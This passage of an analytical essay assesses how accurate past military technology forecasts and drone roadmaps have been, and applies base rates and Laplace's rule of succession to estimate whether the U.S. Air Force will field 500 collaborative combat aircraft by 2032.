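He was right about 19 of 29 technologies, or 66 percent. By his own revised ratings, 24 of the 29 advanced moderately, so predicting "moderate" for every technology would have scored 83 percent while missing the changes in computers and robotics, which mattered most. A high accuracy score can therefore come from many safe forecasts, and it is weak evidence that the forecaster caught the important changes.

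O'Hanlon's explanation of his robotics mistake is more useful than the score. He had looked at technologies one at a time, so he underestimated what would happen when small computers, sensors and radios were combined in one machine. The wars after 2001 then gave American forces an urgent reason to use such machines. In *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, he concludes more generally that laboratory progress is partly foreseeable over 20 years, but that how military organizations will use it is much harder to predict. Project Maven and Ukraine's cheap attack drones both fit that description, since each combined existing parts.

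### Method and horizon

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy and found statistically significant effects for only two, the forecasting method and the number of years ahead. Forecasts extrapolated from numerical data were the most accurate about when an event would happen. Forecasts drawn from experts were better at predicting whether an event would happen at all, because more of the events they forecast eventually happened.

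Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as successful if the event occurred within 30 percent of the forecast period before or after the forecast year, so a forecast made ten years ahead had to come true between year 7 and year 13. They report that 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of longer ones.

The official plans' record looks almost identical only if a claim counts as correct whenever it came true, however late. By that count, 38 percent of their claims up to ten years ahead came true, and 11 percent of the longer ones did. Under the 30 percent rule, measured from the middle of a roadmap's window, only 2 of the 25 official claims with a window pass: the signals sensors on Global Hawk and the switch to an all-Reaper fleet. The supercomputer forecast fails because the machine came ten years too soon. A third claim, the $10,000 processor,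 passes if dated to 2025 instead of 2017.

Two of Fye and colleagues' other findings do not match the military cases well. Forecasts in their study erred early about as often as late, while the roadmaps' errors on vehicles and weapons were all in the same direction. Forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic machines were also more accurate than others, which their data could not explain. Part of the reason may be that a civilian robot can be sold without an act of Congress. Forecasts from government documents took more interpretation than others but succeeded about as often, so there is no sign that officials are bad forecasters in general.

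### Why 76 percent and 26 percent can both be right

Kott and Perconti's definition of success matters most. They counted a forecast as true if, by 2020, any technologically advanced country had a finished system that had passed its tests, a product on sale, or a machine in operational use, even as an experiment. They chose this definition to measure technology separately from politics, since armies often wait for a war before they buy.

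One forecast was that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Six of the eight experts who scored it called it entirely true, although no US Army unit had an unmanned tank. Russia's troubled trial of the Uran-9 in Syria would have been enough to make it true. Congress's goal for unmanned Army ground vehicles counts as a clear failure because it required a fleet of them.

The official plans score 63 percent if demonstrations count as successes. This closes most of the gap with the Army study, in which 70 percent of physical forecasts scored at least 0.5, although several of the official demonstrations would not have met Kott and Perconti's standard.

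Deadlines explain some of the rest. Nearly all of the 1990s forecasts had the same distant deadline, so a technology that arrived in 2001 earned the same credit as one that arrived in 2019. The 2005 roadmap assigned each mission to a five-year window. If it had given all eleven missions a 2030 deadline, none of its forecasts would have failed yet.

Who made the forecasts also matters. Most of the 1990s forecasters had no program to defend, and O'Hanlon was arguing against hype. At least five of the 81 statements say that something will *not* happen, for example that ground vehicles and aircraft will not carry laser weapons. Official plans have no such entries because they list only what their publishers expect to build. But independence can't fully explain the difference in accuracy, because the 2005 staff ran no aircraft program either.

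Kott and Perconti also left out technologies that belong purely to air or naval warfare, since their experts knew ground warfare best. That excluded most combat aircraft of the kind that lowered the official roadmaps' accuracy. The judges were Army scientists, from the same service as Kott and Perconti, and the study concludes that forecasts are valuable for managing Army research. This needn't have biased the scores, and anyone can repeat the exercise with the published list of statements, but skeptical outsiders might have scored the vaguer statements lower.

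Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that arrived without anyone forecasting them, and they call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study. So a source that never mentioned Maven would not be scored lower for it.

Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, argues from the 76 percent accuracy rate that the Pentagon should have known in the 1990s that the technology for Future Combat Systems was decades away. He has a good case, since O'Hanlon saw nothing in engine or armor trends to support fast, lightly armored vehicles that could replace the Abrams tank, and forecast that tanks would get no lighter. But the Army's study group, another of Kott's five sources, forecast light vehicles with much more firepower and speed. A planner in 1999 who had both documents and knew that such forecasts were right three times in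 four still could not have told which to believe. When forecasts conflict, the studies suggest trusting the one that extrapolated a measured trend, and being more careful with claims about vehicles than with claims about computers.

### Three dates instead of one

A roadmap entry usually gives one date for a capability. A forecaster should split it into three: the year when the necessary machine or processor exists, the year of the first demonstration of the whole task, and the year of fielding. The three can be many years apart:

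| Capability | Hardware | Demonstration | Fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in drone video | 2012 or earlier | 2012, with photographs | December 2017 |
| Dogfighting by AI | 2020 or earlier | 2020 in simulation, 2023 in the air | None yet |
| Refueling fighters from a carrier drone | 2019 | 2021 | 2029, if the schedule holds |
| Unmanned wingman | 2025 | Partly, in 2026 | None yet |

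The tanker's hardware date is 2019, when Boeing's test aircraft first flew (Defense One, 2026). The wingman's demonstration is only partial because no test has yet combined its main tasks. In July 2026 the U.S. Air Force (2026) reported that a YFQ-44A had fired a live air-to-air missile, but at a virtual target.

The best evidence for correcting a roadmap's date depends on what the date predicts. Trend lines work for hardware, as Albright and the 2005 processor forecasts suggest. For a demonstration, expert judgment helps establish whether the task is possible at all, but the forecaster has to specify what the test must include, because a mock attack on simulated radars is much easier than a real one. For software, the civilian state of the art is a better guide than any defense document, and the roadmap's date may be too late. Fielding depends on money, testing and demand, and the best evidence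 for a fielding date is how often similar promises came true.

This split also prevents a common mistake in AI forecasting, applying the military's delays to AI itself. Evidence that weapons arrive late is about fielding and gives no reason to expect slower progress in the software.

### Turning past claims into a probability

Suppose that k of n similar claims came true. The obvious estimate for the next one is k divided by n, but with few cases this gives silly answers. None of the nine weapon claims came true, and nobody should conclude that the next one has no chance at all. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, is

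probability = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It assumes, before seeing any cases, that every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, then averages those rates, weighting each by how probable it is given the record. For the weapon claims, it gives 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 percent.

The rule gives 50 percent when there are no cases, so it pulls estimates for small groups toward that figure. This starting point is too high for a field where most claims fail. The rule also treats the cases as independent. If the five weapon failures that share J-UCAS as a cause count as one, the estimate rises to 14 percent.

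Deciding which claims are similar is harder. The Air Force's plan for 500 unmanned wingmen, or collaborative combat aircraft, shows how much depends on that decision.

### Five hundred wingmen by 2032

DefenseScoop quotes Air Force Secretary Troy Meink as saying in September 2026, "We intend to have at least 500 of these in service by 2032". That is a goal, it concerns a weapon, it looks about six years ahead, and it builds on aircraft that already fly. Each of these descriptions puts it in a different group of past claims:

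| Group of past claims | On time | Estimate by the rule | Came true at all | Estimate by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scorable claims | 4 of 27 | 17% | 7 of 27 | 28% |
| Due in 6 to 10 years | 2 of 11 | 23% | 4 of 11 | 38% |
| Goals | 0 of 10 | 8% | 0 of 10 | 8% |
| Weapons | 0 of 9 | 9% | 0 of 9 | 9% |
| Built on something that already existed | 2 of 7 | 33% | 5 of 7 | 67% |

The estimates for arriving on time range from 8 to 33 percent. The groups overlap, so averaging their estimates isn't strictly justified, but roughly 15 to 20 percent is a fair starting point.

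The details of this plan lower the estimate, because the target is new and has grown quickly. In March 2026 the Air Force was reconsidering an older figure of 100 aircraft by 2029, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*. In April, officials told Congress they planned to buy more than 150 before fiscal 2031, according to Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031*. Less than five months later the figure was 500, according to Trevithick's (2026) *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*.

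If the Air Force has about 150 aircraft when fiscal 2031 begins, in October 2030, it will need another 350 in the next 27 months to reach 500 by the end of 2032, or about 155 a year. The 2027 budget request covers only about 33 aircraft. If delivery takes a year, the Air Force would have to order the other 467 in its four budgets from 2028 to 2031, or about 117 a year. At the planned price, that would cost $3.5 billion a year, three and a half times the 2027 request.

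A reasonable estimate of the probability that 500 aircraft will be in service by the end of 2032 is therefore about 10 percent. A 2028 budget request for 100 or more aircraft would be a good reason to raise it.

A much smaller claim, that at least one ordinary combat squadron will be flying these aircraft by the end of 2032, seems to deserve a much higher probability, something like 80 percent. By the rule, about two in three past claims built on existing machines came true, on time or late. The Air Force has also signed contracts for the aircraft and, separately, for their autonomy software, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Although the two claims come from the same speech about the same aircraft, lumping them together would hide most of what a forecaster can know.

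### Adding the slip

For a claim that is likely to come true late, the next step is to add the median past delay to its date. Three official claims came true late: the all-Reaper fleet by about a year and a half, the Triton patrol drone by 5 years and target recognition by 7, so the median is 5 years. It would still be 5 if the Navy's tanker and the first wingman squadron both arrive in 2029, which would make them 9 and 4 years late.

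That median covers only fulfilled claims. Across all 25 claims with a time window, the median delay is at least 6 years, counting each unfulfilled claim's delay so far.

If the 500 wingmen are five years late, they will arrive at the end of 2037. A shorter forecast period should probably bring a shorter delay, though, and the three late claims had a median delay of half their forecast period. This claim's forecast period is six years, so a delay of half that gives a date around the start of 2036. A sensible range for the full number is therefore 2036 to 2038, if the Air Force still wants 500 by then. It may well not, since it has changed the figure often. Over a decade it could replace these models with better ones, and the original claim would then fail for a good reason.

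### How late other weapon programs run

Programs other than drones have these delays too. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 of the Pentagon's largest programs, most of them for crewed machines, missiles or satellites. The 43 that had reached initial operational capability had taken an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 that had not yet reached it were expected to take 149 months.

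Those averages would put even the first unit between 2035 and 2036, counting from April 2024, when the Air Force picked two companies to build wingman prototypes. That is probably too pessimistic, because the wingman is smaller and simpler than a submarine or a bomber, and a program can go faster when the technology is ready. GAO cites the F-15EX, an updated version of an old fighter, which began with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. But the 11-year average leaves out programs that ended early, and GAO lists three large ones that the Pentagon had canceled, had cut back or was considering canceling after more than 5, 7 and 13 years of development.

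Official dates also keep moving. GAO's 2025 review found that the average time programs expected to need to deliver a first capability had risen by 18 months in a year. Part of the increase came from changes in which programs were included, but taken at face value, the programs ended the year further from delivery than they began it. Revised schedules are not much more reliable than the originals. The Navy set a new schedule for its MQ-25 tanker in 2024, and by 2026 the tanker was two years behind it, according to Legis1. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that a group of 13 new destroyers went from 41 months behind schedule to 55 in one year.

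The official drone forecasts that came true were late by about as much as ordinary warships and aircraft are, but an unusual number never came true.

Forecasters should check whether a program's intermediate steps have slipped, because the headline date is often the last thing to change. In GAO's 2026 review, only two programs officially postponed their first capability by about a year or more, but eight others postponed the required earlier tests and production decisions while keeping the final date. Six more had no current date. Immature technology is another warning sign. The Pentagon's fast track is meant to take no more than five years, but of 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with technology that was not ready.

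### What roadmaps are good for

A roadmap is better evidence of what officials want than of when they will get it. The Air Force's 2009 description of the wingman, for example, is useful for predicting which uses of AI a military will pay for, even if every date beside it is wrong.

It also helps to compare the number promised with the number funded. In his September speech, Meink also promised "tens of thousands" of cheap cruise missiles by 2030. DefenseScoop reports that the 2027 budget documents include nearly 28,000 of them over five years, with production due to start that autumn. The missile goal may still slip, but it matches a budget plan, while the published budget for the wingmen covers a small fraction of the promised 500. The small share of research money for autonomy in the 2005 roadmap was a similar warning sign.

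The lists of obstacles have held up best. The Air Force's 2014 conditions for letting one crew run several drones still explain why crews rarely do, and the challenges for strike drones that staff listed in 2005 are still a fair checklist. A forecaster can use such a list to ask which obstacles have since been removed and whether the evidence comes from a realistic test.

In these lists, planners tend to include technical problems but leave out the possibility that nobody will want the machine. Roadmaps also give little detail on how autonomy would work. Sigala (2019), in *United States Air Force Applications of Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)*, a master's thesis by an Air Force captain, found that they set out a 25-year vision without practical guidance on building autonomy into aircraft for particular missions. He therefore asked the people who fly, buy and research the drones.
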